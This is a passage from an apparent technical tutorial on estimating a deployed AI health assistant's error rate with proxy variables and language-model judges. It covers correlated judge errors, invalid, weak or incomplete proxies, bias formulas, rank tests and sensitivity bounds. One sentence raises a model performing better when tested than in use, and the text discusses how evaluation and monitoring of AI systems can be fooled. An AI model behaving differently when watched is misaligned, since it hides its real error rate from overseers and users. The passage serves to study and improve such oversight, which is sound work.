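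Platanios and colleagues also developed a method for dependent mistakes. Three graders have seven unknown error rates: one for each grader, one for each pair and one for all three together. The three pairwise agreement rates can't determine them, and the rate at which all three agree follows from those three, so it adds no information. Among the solutions that fit, they choose the one with the least dependence between mistakes. On two real datasets, their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. In the example, though, a solution with no dependence fits the agreement rates perfectly, so this method would also return 0.053.

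### Language models as the three signals

Using three language models as graders is cheap, but their mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also affect grading, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The judges in the study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

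Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the dependence for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the panel was worth

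9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges

The judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Ambiguous items explain only part of this difference. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

In the three-grader example, only one pair of graders shares mistakes, with a correlation of just 0.25. If all three pairs had a correlation of 0.39, the graders' estimated error rates would be 0.09, 0.09 and 0.18, when the true rates are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The assistant's estimated error rate would range from 0.19 to 0.31, depending on which grader's verdicts the developer used.

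Choosing models from different companies doesn't prevent correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and conventions missing from the instructions, but the data couldn't separate them.

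*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts the accuracy of language models, using nine small models and 1,440 multiple-choice questions. One method fitted the models' accuracies to their pairwise agreement, and another counted how often each model agreed with a combined verdict. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 with true accuracy. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 and 10 percentage points respectively. Both averages are larger than the 8.4-point difference between the health assistant's evaluation and deployment error rates.

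Agreement is therefore more useful for deciding which models to trust than for measuring how often they are wrong. When Rozza and colleagues combined the nine models' answers on a slightly larger set of questions, weights estimated from agreement gave 76.9% accuracy, and weights estimated from labels gave 76.2%. Small groups were less reliable. For 58 of the 84 possible groups of three models, one version of their method rated all three as worse than guessing, and the combined answers were right only 16% of the time. Giving more weight to repeated samples from each model prevented this in their tests.

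The model of Dawid and Skene assumes a few fixed classes, which can cause errors even when the signals don't share mistakes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if the quality of an answer varies continuously, the model leaves an error in the estimated quality that more data can't remove.

Researchers have tried to model the dependence between judges directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes it to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts, and adds terms for the links between judges, which must also be estimated. When Rozza and colleagues extended their model to include wrong answers that several models tend to share, the combined answers became slightly less accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) instead considers every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers,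 including those with correlated errors. This avoids the independence assumption but doesn't give a single estimate.

A safer approach is to count all the language-model judges as one signal. Steinhardt and Liang point out that a developer with more than three signals can group them into three blocks, and that only the blocks need to be independent of one another. The developer would then need two signals from other sources. For a health assistant, these might be an automatic check of doses against a drug reference and a pharmacist's verdict on the answer.

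Even signals this different can miss the same errors. For example, advice may be dangerous only because of something the user disclosed in an earlier session. If none of the three signals uses that information, all three will mark the answer as acceptable, and their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are.

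## What each failed assumption does to the estimate

The one-proxy estimate for the health assistant was exactly right because the example met every condition. The shortcut version of the calculation makes it easier to see what happens when a condition fails:

estimate = 0.102 + (share of deployment messages with personal details − 0.30) × slope

The slope, Cov(W, L) / Cov(W, X), comes from the evaluation records and should be 0.42. Some failed assumptions make the slope wrong, while others leave it correct but mean that the messages can change for reasons other than a change in who is asking. The table shows the effect of breaking one assumption at a time.

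| What fails | Estimate | True error | Do the records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question comes after the answer, and an error makes "yes" more likely | 0.213 | 0.186 | No |
| A new intent appears in deployment | 0.161 | 0.232 | No |
| People making a decision write differently in deployment | 0.136 | 0.174 | No |
| The proxy is weak | Standard error of 0.09 | 0.186 | Yes |
| There are three intents, but X and W have only two values each | 0.188 | 0.232 | No |

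Except with the weak proxy, each estimate is still closer to the true error than the uncorrected evaluation figure is. With different numbers from those in the example, the uncorrected figure can be closer.

### A proxy recorded after the answer

Suppose the developer asks people whether they are making a personal decision only after they have read the assistant's answer, and a wrong answer makes them 10 percentage points more likely to say yes, perhaps because it alarmed them. Among people who are studying, 10% say yes after a right answer and 20% after a wrong one. Among people making a decision, the figures are 80% and 90%.

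The error rate among people who say yes rises from 0.200 to 0.233, and among people who say no it falls from 0.071 to 0.058. The share of messages with personal details hardly changes in either group, at 53.5% and 22.2%. The slope is now

(0.2326 − 0.0584) / (0.5348 − 0.2217) = 0.556

and the estimate is 0.102 + 0.2 × 0.556 = 0.213. The bridge averages 0.046 for people who are studying and 0.325 for people making a decision, when their error rates are 0.06 and 0.27. It exaggerates the difference between the intents because the errors themselves produced some of the "yes" answers.

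For any proxy that breaks the independence condition in this example,

estimate − true error = change in share × (c_L − 0.42 × c_X) / Cov(W, X)

where c_L is the average covariance of W with the error within the hidden groups, and c_X is its average covariance with the message. Both are zero for a valid proxy. The two enter with opposite signs, so a link to the error and a link to the message push the estimate in different directions:

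| How the answer to the question depends on the conversation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| "Yes" is 0.1 more likely after an error | 0.213 |
| "Yes" is 0.1 less likely after an error | 0.156 |
| "Yes" is 0.1 more likely after a message with personal details | 0.170 |
| "Yes" is 0.1 less likely after a message with personal details | 0.221 |
| "Yes" is 0.1 more likely after an error, and 0.1 more likely after personal details | 0.191 |

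The direction also depends on how the users changed. If people making a decision had fallen to 10% of deployment, the slope of 0.556 would give an estimate of 0.074, below the true 0.081.

We can't detect any of this from the evaluation records, because the same records could also arise if the two answers marked the hidden groups exactly. A timestamp would show that the question came after the answer, but not whether the answer influenced the reply.

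Simulations in causal inference show that using an invalid proxy can bias an estimate more than using none. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) reports results from 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 records each, with a true treatment effect of 2. With a valid proxy, the average estimate was off by 0.001, and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. With an invalid proxy, which affected both the outcome and the other proxy, the average estimate was off by 0.26, and only 45% of the intervals contained the true effect. An analysis that ignored the hidden factor was off by 0.16.

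*Proximal mediation analysis* (2021), which concerns effects that pass through an intermediate variable, includes two simulations with invalid proxies. The proxy estimates were off by 0.40 and −0.34, compared with 0.31 and 0.26 for ordinary regression. In the first simulation, the typical confidence interval was only 0.41 wide, and 3–4% of the intervals contained the true value. Researchers choose the size of the violations in such simulations, so the results don't indicate how often real proxies are this bad, but they show that a narrow interval is not evidence that a proxy is valid.

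Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, warn that even when there are many candidate proxies, a single invalid one can severely bias methods that assume all of them are valid. Their method looks for candidates that imply the same value for an unknown coefficient. In one example, three of four candidates agree and the fourth implies twice their value, so the fourth is probably invalid. In another, the candidates split two against two, and the data can't show which pair is right. The "fortified" estimators require a minimum number of valid treatment-side proxies, but the analyst doesn't need to know which ones are valid. With one valid treatment-side proxy out of two, the best of these estimators had almost no bias and was only slightly noisier than an estimator given the valid one, though it still needed a valid proxy on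 the outcome side.

### An intent that appears only in deployment

Suppose 40% of deployment users are studying, 40% are making a decision about their own care, and 20% have a new purpose, such as checking a treatment plan that another AI system wrote. The assistant makes errors on half of these new requests, and 40% of them contain personal details. The true error rate is

0.4 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.232

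Personal details appear in 44% of all messages, so the estimate is 0.102 + 0.14 × 0.42 = 0.161.

The estimator treats the new users as a mixture of the old ones. The bridge's average over their messages is −0.024 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.144, which is 0.356 below their actual error rate. Because they make up a fifth of deployment, this gap lowers the overall estimate by 0.071, which is the whole shortfall. A new intent with an error rate below 0.144 would make the estimate too high instead. If the new users were novelists asking for background, with an error rate of 0.02, the true overall rate would be 0.136 and the estimate would still be 0.161.

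The deployment logs look ordinary because a population with 52% of people studying and 48% making a decision would also send personal details in 44% of messages. Testing more people with the two familiar intents would make the estimate more precise without moving it towards 0.232. Combining the bridge with proxy weights doesn't help either, because no evaluation record represents the new users, whatever its weight.

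Real messages contain more information than a yes-or-no summary, and people with a new purpose may use new vocabulary or raise new topics. A developer who reads a sample of unusual messages might notice the treatment plans. But someone with a new intent can also use familiar words. The question "what are the side effects of metformin" is worded the same when the person asking intends to give the drug to someone else without a prescription.

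### People with the same intent write differently

In the evaluation, 70% of people making a decision give personal details. Suppose only 50% do in deployment, perhaps because testers had been promised confidentiality. The assistant makes fewer errors on messages without details, so the error rate for these people falls from 0.27 to 0.25, and the true overall rate is

0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.174

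Details now appear in 38% of messages, which gives an estimate of 0.102 + 0.08 × 0.42 = 0.136. This estimate is based on the old writing habits, so fewer details are taken to mean fewer users making a decision. Under those habits, 38% would mean that only 36% of users were making a decision, when the true share is 60%.

The size of this bias depends on how many people changed their writing and by how much:

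group's share × change in its use of details × (0.42 − effect of details on its error)

For people making a decision, this is 0.6 × (−0.2) × (0.42 − 0.10) = −0.038. The slope of 0.42 comes from comparing people with different intents. When the same people write differently, their error changes by only 0.10 for each unit of change in the share, so the estimate moves too far. If people give more details than before, it moves too far in the other direction, as in the earlier example of the redesigned form.

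A change in the error itself is worse, because it needn't affect the messages, and then no amount of unlabelled deployment data can reveal it. Suppose a drug recall makes the assistant's knowledge out of date, and the error rate for people making a decision rises to 0.35 while they write as before. The true overall rate is then 0.234, but the estimate remains 0.186. The estimate is also too low if the model makes fewer errors on the same kinds of message when it is being tested than when it is in use.

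### A weak proxy

Suppose the question is valid but so confusing that 45% of people who are studying say yes, compared with 55% of people making a decision. The estimator is still right in very large samples, but Cov(W, X), which is in the slope's denominator, falls from 0.056 to 0.008.

The weights show the effect most clearly. They still have to average 0.5 for people who are studying and 3 for people making a decision:

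0.55 × r(no) + 0.45 × r(yes) = 0.5

0.45 × r(no) + 0.55 × r(yes) = 3

The solution is −10.75 and 14.25, compared with 0.143 and 3.71 for the original question. With 2,000 records, each extra error by someone who answered no now lowers the estimate by about 0.005. The standard error rises from 0.017 to 0.092, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.37. Restoring the original precision would take about 59,000 graded records.

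Unlike the previous failures, this one is visible. On average, 31.7% of people who say yes give personal details, compared with 28.5% of people who say no. The gap of 3.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 2 points. In about 6% of evaluations of this size, the gap would have the wrong sign. In others it would be close to zero, which would make the slope very large. The usual formula for the standard error is also unreliable here, because it assumes that the gap, which is the slope's denominator, is known fairly well.

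Ignoring the proxy can be the better choice. Weighting by the message alone gives an estimate with a bias of 0.058, but its typical error is smaller than that of the weak-proxy estimate until the evaluation has about 5,000 records. Huang and McCartan (2025) note the same trade-off for causal effects in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*. An estimate that ignores the hidden factor can have the lower mean squared error even when the proxies are valid.

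*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of proxies by the smallest singular value of a matrix. Here, the matrix is the table of how often each answer to the question occurs with each kind of message. Its smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which the table can scale the length of a list of numbers. The value is 0.089 for the original question and 0.015 for the confusing one, and dividing by a smaller factor magnifies sampling errors more.

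Their remedy is ridge regularisation, which accepts small violations of the bridge equations in exchange for smaller coefficients. The developer minimises

(sum of squared misses in the bridge equations) + λ × [m(0)² + m(1)²]

with the equations written in shares of all the evaluation records. The penalty stabilises m but also biases it. With λ = 0.0002 and no sampling error, the estimate is 0.183 for the original question and 0.139 for the confusing one. With the confusing question, even this light penalty undoes more than half of the correction.

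Estimating both the bridge and the weights reduces the damage from a weak proxy. The weakness magnifies the errors in both, and the older bound on the combined bias counts it twice because it multiplies separate bounds on the two errors. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a light enough penalty, the weakness enters the bias only once. In their numerical example, the older bound was about 50 times too large. Their result still requires the proxy's strength to shrink more slowly than 1/√n as the sample grows. For 2,000 records, 1/√n is 0.022, which lies between the strengths of the two questions, although the condition doesn't set a cut-off for a single sample.

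*Proximal mediation analysis* also includes two simulations with weak proxies. The proxy method's confidence intervals contained the true value at least 97% of the time, but their average width was more than 1,000, and the median width ranged from about 2 to 18. Ordinary regression gave intervals less than 1 wide, but they contained the true value 5% of the time in one simulation and 87% in the other. When a proxy is valid but weak, the interval is at least wide enough to show how little the data can determine.

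Weakness also magnifies the bias from any invalidity, because Cov(W, X) is in the denominator of the earlier bias formula. If an error raises the probability of "yes" by 0.1, the estimate is 0.213 with the original question and 0.335 with the confusing one. If it raises the probability by 0.01, the estimates are 0.189 and 0.205. A developer who replaces an informative question with a vaguer one to weaken its link to the error may therefore increase the bias.

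### More hidden groups than the data can separate

Suppose the developer learns about the people who check treatment plans and recruits some for a new evaluation. The shares are now 75% studying, 20% making a decision and 5% checking plans. Half of the people checking plans answer yes. The evaluation now includes every intent in deployment, but X and W still have two values each.

The evaluation error rate is 0.124, 31% of messages contain personal details, and the slope is 0.496. The deployment shares are 40%, 40% and 20% as before, so the estimate is 0.124 + 0.13 × 0.496 = 0.188. This is better than 0.161 but still well below the true error rate of 0.232.

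A straight line can match two error rates, but here it would have to match three:

| Intent | Average of the bridge | True error | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 0.069 | 0.06 | +0.009 |
| Personal decision | 0.317 | 0.27 | +0.047 |
| Checking a plan | 0.169 | 0.50 | −0.331 |

The bridge equations hold because these misses cancel both among people who answer yes and among people who answer no. In deployment, they cancel only for certain mixes of users. With 40% of users studying, the estimate would be correct if about 8.5% were checking plans. With 20% checking plans, the estimate is too low. With none, it would be too high, at 0.218 compared with a true error of 0.186.

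The evaluation records again fit two groups, so we can't detect the third group from them. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) points out that completeness is not testable. A simulation in *Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (2021) has a similar mismatch, with two hidden factors but only one proxy of each type, and the proxies' relevance conditions fail by design.

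Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions*, derived the bias of linear models with too many hidden factors. In one case, an extra factor affects both proxies but neither the treatment nor the outcome. For a health assistant, the extra factor might be talkativeness, if talkative people give more details and say yes more readily. When the treatment's effect is the same for everyone and the extra factor relates the two proxies in the same direction as the main hidden factor does, the proxy estimate always has less bias than the unadjusted estimate. When the extra factor relates them in the opposite direction, the proxy estimate can be arbitrarily worse.

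This follows from the formula for the health assistant. A positive link between W and the message within each group increases Cov(W, X), which makes the slope too small and leaves part of the bias uncorrected. A negative link reduces Cov(W, X), and the estimate can become extreme as the covariance approaches zero. If the covariance falls below zero, the correction has the wrong sign. Cobzaru and colleagues tentatively recommend choosing proxies that are positively associated. They also found settings in which ordinary regression on both proxies was less biased than the proximal method, so their comparison of the proximal method with no adjustment sets a low standard.

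### Failures that cancel

When two conditions fail at once, the estimate can still be close to the truth, and fixing only one of them can make it worse. When both errors and personal details make "yes" more likely, the estimate is 0.191, which is 0.005 too high. If a developer removed only the link to personal details, the estimate would rise to 0.213, which is 0.027 too high.

Huang and McCartan's formula shows which failures can offset each other in a linear model. One part of the bias comes from a direct link between the treatment-side proxy and the outcome, which corresponds here to a link between W and the error. The other part is proportional to a difference:

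(link between the two proxies × link between the hidden factor and the treatment) − (link between the outcome-side proxy and the treatment × link between the hidden factor and the treatment-side proxy)

In error estimation, X is the outcome-side proxy, and the treatment corresponds to the population. The first product is then the strength of any link between W and the message, multiplied by how much the mix of intents changes. The second is how much people's writing changes within an intent, multiplied by how informative W is about intent. For example, if people making a decision give fewer details in deployment, the estimate is 0.136. If "yes" is also 0.1 less likely after a message with personal details, the slope rises to 0.594 and the estimate rises to 0.150, which is closer to the true value of 0.174.

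Correcting for one hidden factor can also remove an error that was offsetting another. Suppose people making a decision rise to 60% of users, as in the original example, but deployment users are also healthier in a way that neither the message nor the question reflects. If this lowers every error rate by 40%, the true rate is 0.112. The uncorrected estimate of 0.102 is then close, while the proxy estimate is still 0.186. Cobzaru and colleagues found cases like this when one factor affected both proxies, another affected neither, and the two biased the unadjusted estimate in opposite directions.

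Analysts can seldom tell from real data which assumption has failed. Huang and McCartan reanalysed a study of whether secret-police surveillance reduced individual protest in Communist Poland. Their proxies were the number of local priests secretly working with the police and whether Russia had once occupied the area. The estimated effect was −0.30 when they adjusted only for recorded variables, −0.81 when they used the number of priests as an instrumental variable, and −0.63 when they used the proxies. All three estimates were statistically significant, but the largest was almost three times the smallest. The standard errors, between 0.05 and 0.11, did not show which assumptions were wrong.

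### When the model changes its own users

A deployed assistant affects who keeps using it and what they use it for. The proxy estimate remains valid if this changes only the mix of intents. For example, if good answers to personal questions attract more people with decisions to make, an estimate from new logs is still right, because the derivation doesn't depend on why the mix changed. The developer only has to repeat the calculation as the users change.

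The estimate goes wrong when the assistant changes who is in a hidden group. Suppose half of the people making a decision have straightforward questions, with an error rate of 0.12, and the other half have hard ones, with an error rate of 0.42. Otherwise they write the same kinds of messages and answer the proxy question alike. The assistant might drive away people with hard questions by serving them badly, or its reputation might attract more of them:

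| | Share making a decision | Their error rate | Estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60% | 0.27 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Half the people with hard questions leave | 53% | 0.22 | 0.171 | 0.145 |
| The number with hard questions doubles | 69% | 0.32 | 0.205 | 0.240 |

In both cases, the estimator correctly measures the change in how many people are making a decision, but it still applies an error rate of 0.27 to them. Its estimate is therefore too high when the hard cases leave and too low when they arrive. Underestimating the error is more dangerous, because people may bring harder questions just when they have come to trust the assistant. The fall to 0.145 doesn't mean the assistant has improved, since it answers every question as badly as before.

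In the deployment logs, the share of messages with personal details changes only modestly, to 46% or 55%. Including difficulty in the hidden factor would help only if the proxy and the message summary could distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

People also learn how to use an assistant. They may leave out their medical history once they know that it remembers them, or add details because it keeps asking for them. In both cases, people write differently for the same intent, so the earlier bias formula applies. Donated chat histories can show that the same people's use has changed, but not how much of the change the assistant caused.

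An evaluation with first-time testers misses all these effects, because the assistant hasn't yet influenced who is in the group or how they write. Testers recruited from current users would reflect the effects up to the date of the test, but the sample would leave out people who had already stopped using the assistant. The evaluation also stops describing the system in use if the developer responds to a high estimate by adding a warning or having a clinician review messages with personal details.

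## Tests, bounds and small labelled samples

The data in the previous section showed only one of the five failures, the weak proxy. A developer can catch more of them with finer message categories, a second proxy, another evaluation population or some graded answers from deployment. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

### The rank of the evaluation table

The table of X against W needs only evaluation records. The gap in personal details between people who answered yes and those who answered no is 30.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, so the proxy clearly carries some information. But a two-by-two table can't reveal a third hidden group.

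A larger table can sometimes be used to test whether two variables are unrelated within each of k hidden groups. If they are, the table of their joint frequencies is a sum of k rank-one tables, one for each group, so its rank is at most k. Mazaheri, Gordon and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations*. They also provide a statistical test of the rank, which they found more reliable than checking whether the smallest singular values fall below a cut-off.

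Suppose the developer adds a "not sure" answer to the question and treats messages containing a pasted treatment plan as a third kind of message. If there are only two hidden groups, the mix of messages for "not sure" must lie on the straight line through the mixes for "no" and "yes". Suppose plans make up 1% of messages from people who answered no, 3% from people who answered yes and 20% from people who weren't sure. Along that line, the share of messages with personal details rises by about 30 points for every 2-point rise in the share with plans, so it would pass 100% long before plans reached 20%. There must therefore be a third group, or the answer must be related to the message within a group.

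A table of rank 2 can come from more than two groups. If people checking plans write like a mixture of the other users, including them doesn't change the rank, whatever their error rate.

For real text with several evaluation populations, Rahiminasab and colleagues suggest checking the effective rank of the estimated proxy distributions, roughly the number of clearly different patterns in them. If a better proxy or a more varied set of populations raises this number without improving predictions in deployment, the proxy may be missing the differences that matter to the outcome.

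### Deployment inputs that no mix of groups can produce

If only the mix of groups has changed, some set of non-negative group shares must reproduce the deployment inputs. When the developer has recovered the groups, the check is to choose shares q(u) that add up to 1 and minimise

Σₓ [Q(x) − Σᵤ q(u) × P(x | u)]²

The developer then compares the remaining gap with the gaps in simulated samples of the same size.

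This test is weak because it summarises each message as only a yes or no. Even without recovering the groups, the evaluation records limit the possible properties of each group, because no combination of message and error can have a negative frequency. In a two-group model of the health assistant, each group's share of messages with personal details must be between 15% and 93%. The deployment share of 50% passes, as would any other share in that range.

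Finer categories make a new intent easier to detect. In the earlier example, a fifth of deployment users were checking treatment plans. If half of them paste in the plan, plans appear in at least 10% of deployment messages. If neither of the original groups pastes plans in more than 3% of messages, no mix of the two can reach 10%, and 2,000 deployment messages would be more than enough to detect the difference.

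Such a result means there is a new group or the old groups write differently, but the developer can't tell which from the inputs alone. A good fit is weaker evidence, because some failures leave the messages looking ordinary.

### Two proxies for the same intent

Suppose the developer also recorded how each tester was recruited, and that 80% of people making a decision came through a patients' association, compared with 10% of people studying. If both proxies are valid, they should give the same estimate, apart from sampling error. The table applies both proxies to the earlier failures, assuming that recruitment is a valid proxy in the first three rows. In the last row, 10% of people checking plans come through the association, and half of people checking plans answer yes to the question.

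| What fails | Estimate from the question | Estimate from recruitment | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question comes after the answer | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| A new intent appears in deployment | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.232 |
| People making a decision write differently | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.174 |
| There are three intents in both populations | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.232 |

The comparison tests the slope each proxy produces. In the second and third rows, both slopes are right, but the estimates share an error because both interpret the deployment messages the same way. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, state the general rule that differences between estimates depend only on differences between their biases, so adding the same bias to every estimate leaves those differences unchanged. Disagreement shows that at least one assumption is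 false, but not which one. In the last row, the true error lies outside the range between the two estimates.

Overlapping confidence intervals are a poor way to judge disagreement. With 2,000 records, the intervals in the first row run from 0.177 to 0.249 and from 0.153 to 0.219. But both estimates use the same messages and errors, so much of their sampling error cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference is

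variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

This gives a standard error of about 0.013, so the difference of 0.027 would be statistically significant in about half of evaluations of this size. In practice, the developer can bootstrap both estimates together.

The two proxies also allow a stricter rank test. Mazaheri and colleagues combine yes-or-no variables into larger ones. The developer can do the same by making a table with the four combinations of answer and recruitment as rows and the four combinations of message and error as columns. With two hidden groups and valid proxies, the table's rank is at most 2. If errors influence the answer, the rank rises above 2, though the developer may need far more than 2,000 records to detect a small effect.

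Parente and Santos Silva (2012) argue in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions* that these tests, which check whether surplus equations agree, give little information about whether the underlying assumptions are valid.

Disagreement between proxies is useful even when its cause is unclear. *Beyond Validity* (2026), a study of proxies in macroeconomics, uses it to derive an upper limit on the proxies' quality. For the assistant, if the estimates differ by 0.027 in very large samples, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.0135 or more.

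### Holding out an evaluation population

A developer with several evaluation populations can hide the errors from one, treat it as deployment and compare the estimate with the measured error rate. Using the weekday evaluation to predict the weekend one, where 45% of messages contain personal details, gives

0.102 + (0.45 − 0.30) × 0.42 = 0.165

This is the true weekend error rate. If the question came after the answer, the slope would be 0.556 and the estimate 0.185, which is 0.020 too high. With 2,000 records from each population, the standard error of this difference is about 0.017, so one comparison would usually not detect the problem. Unlike a second proxy, a hold-out can reveal a change in how people write or in how often the model errs, if the change occurs between the evaluation populations.

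Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, use past misses to widen the interval for a new population. Their "proxy" is a substitute for the outcome, such as a classifier's score, but the method works with any estimate that has a record of misses. Let dₖ be the estimate minus the measured value in past population k. The model assumes that the underlying bias in each population is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance γ²:

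ρ = average of dₖ

γ² = variance of dₖ − average sampling variance of dₖ

adjusted interval = estimate − ρ ± 1.96 × √(sampling variance of the estimate + γ²)

If the estimate of γ² is negative, it is set to zero. The calculation uses only the old estimates and their standard errors, so the developer doesn't have to keep individual conversations.

Suppose the estimates for six hold-outs of the health assistant missed by 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0.00, 0.04 and −0.02, each with a standard error of 0.016. Then ρ is 0.01 and γ is about 0.015, so the deployment estimate falls from 0.186 to 0.176 and its interval widens from 0.153–0.219 to 0.132–0.220. Six misses are too few to estimate ρ and γ precisely, so Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend resampling the past populations as well, which would usually widen the interval further.

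In the simulations, ordinary intervals became less reliable as samples grew, because sampling error shrank but the bias remained. The adjusted intervals stopped shrinking once bias was the main source of error. When the original method was correct, the adjustment made little difference.

They also tested the method on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments on news articles. For each of 25 publications, a classifier estimated the share of toxic comments, and they checked whether its 95% interval overlapped the interval from human labels. The adjustment raised the overlap rate from 64% to 96%. The average width rose from 0.5 to 1.3 times that of the human-label intervals, so using the labels would have been more informative. In controlled experiments, overlap rose from 68% to 100% and relative width from 1.2 to 2.9. Overlap is a lenient test, because two intervals can overlap even when one misses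 the true value.

The method assumes that the bias in deployment comes from the same distribution as the earlier biases. If the estimates were only slightly off between weekdays and weekends, that is weak evidence that they will be accurate after a launch in a new country.

### Why independence and completeness resist testing

No data can refute conditional independence if the number of hidden groups is unlimited. The message, the answer and the error have eight possible combinations. If each combination had its own group, nothing would vary within a group, so the three variables would be independent there. Mazaheri and colleagues use this construction to show that enough hidden groups can reproduce any distribution.

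Cobzaru and colleagues therefore say that independence is hardly an assumption, since it presumably holds for some sufficiently detailed U. But more detail makes the rank condition less plausible; a yes-or-no proxy, for example, can't distinguish eight groups. The tests above work because they limit the number of groups, so they test that limit and independence together.

When the variables are continuous, the rank condition becomes a completeness condition. *On the testability of identification in some nonparametric models with endogeneity* (Canay, Santos and Shaikh, 2012) proves that, under general conditions, no useful test of completeness exists. If a test wrongly declares completeness at most 5% of the time when completeness fails, it will also declare it at most 5% of the time when completeness holds. The developer would do at least as well by ignoring the data and declaring completeness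 at random 5% of the time.

Completeness can't be reliably tested because distributions without it can come arbitrarily close to distributions with it, as Cui and colleagues note. Suppose the error rate rises and falls very rapidly as a continuous hidden factor changes, and W is a blurred measurement of that factor. These variations may leave a minute trace in the data for W, or none. Completeness can hold in the first case and fails in the second, but no finite sample can reliably tell them apart. This is true even when both variables are observed, as X and W are. Completeness with respect to the hidden U is even harder to check.

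Two later papers offer ways around parts of the problem. Hu and Shiu (2021), in *A simple test of completeness in a class of nonparametric specification*, consider a measurement that equals the quantity of interest plus independent noise. Completeness then fails only if the noise entirely removes some frequency from the quantity's distribution. That frequency would also be missing from the distribution of the measurements, so evidence that none is missing supports completeness. A developer could use this test for a numerical proxy, but would have to assume that the noise is additive and independent of U.

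Freyberger (2017), in *On Completeness and Consistency*, examines how much a failure of completeness would matter. The data can show that all the functions that fit them are close together, even if they can't show that only one function fits. This is often enough for error estimation, because a developer can tolerate several possible bridge functions if they give nearly the same deployment average.

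### Reporting a range as the violation grows

In a sensitivity analysis, the developer considers a range of possible violations of an assumption that they can't test. Cobzaru and colleagues describe their bias formulas as a first step towards sensitivity analysis for proxy methods. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) introduces two parameters for the direct effects that the proxies should not have, and calculates the causal effect for any values of those parameters.

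For the health assistant, the developer can correct the slope by subtracting c_L and c_X, the within-group covariances from the earlier bias formula:

[Cov(W, L) − c_L] / [Cov(W, X) − c_X]

Suppose an error changes the chance of answering yes by δ. Then c_L is δ times the average variance of L within the groups, which can't exceed L's overall variance of 0.102 × 0.898 = 0.092. The calculation below uses this upper limit and ignores the much smaller c_X that such an effect would create.

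The developer can also allow for people writing differently in deployment. Let τ be the part of the 20-point rise in personal details that came from new writing habits. Then

error rate = 0.102 + (0.20 − τ) × slope + τ × 0.13

The 0.13 is the slope from weighting by the message, a rough substitute for the unknown effect of details within a group.

| Largest effect of an error on the chance of "yes" (δ) | Error rate if writing habits are unchanged | Error rate if they moved the share by up to 5 points either way |
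|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.172–0.201 |
| 5 points | 0.170–0.202 | 0.159–0.221 |
| 10 points | 0.153–0.219 | 0.147–0.241 |
| 20 points | 0.121–0.251 | 0.119–0.282 |

An effect of 10 points creates as much uncertainty as sampling error does with 2,000 records. These ranges exclude sampling error, so the developer has to add it.

It is often easier to ask how large a violation would change a decision. If the developer's limit is an error rate of 0.20, an effect of about 4 points is enough to make the estimate of 0.186 no longer reassuring. But the whole increase over 0.102 could be an artefact of the question only if errors raised the chance of "yes" by at least 26 points. If all of the extra detail came from new writing habits, the formula would give 0.128, the same as weighting by the message.

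### Bounds without the rank condition

Partial identification uses weaker assumptions and gives a range that contains the answer, rather than a single value. In *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues derive such ranges for causal effects without assuming completeness. Their formulas apply to error estimation after the same substitution as before.

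The simplest range uses only the evaluation errors and W:

lowest error rate at any value of W ≤ error rate in Q ≤ highest error rate at any value of W

For the assistant, this range is 0.071 to 0.200, which contains the true rate of 0.186. The bound requires non-negative proxy weights, so the mix of intents in deployment must be a weighted average of the mixes among people who gave different answers. Of the people who answered yes, 67% are making a decision. The bound therefore holds when 60% of deployment users are making a decision, but fails at 80%, where the true error rate is 0.228.

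Another range uses the messages. If the bridge m is never negative, its average can't grow by more than the largest ratio of Q(x) to P(x), or shrink by more than the smallest:

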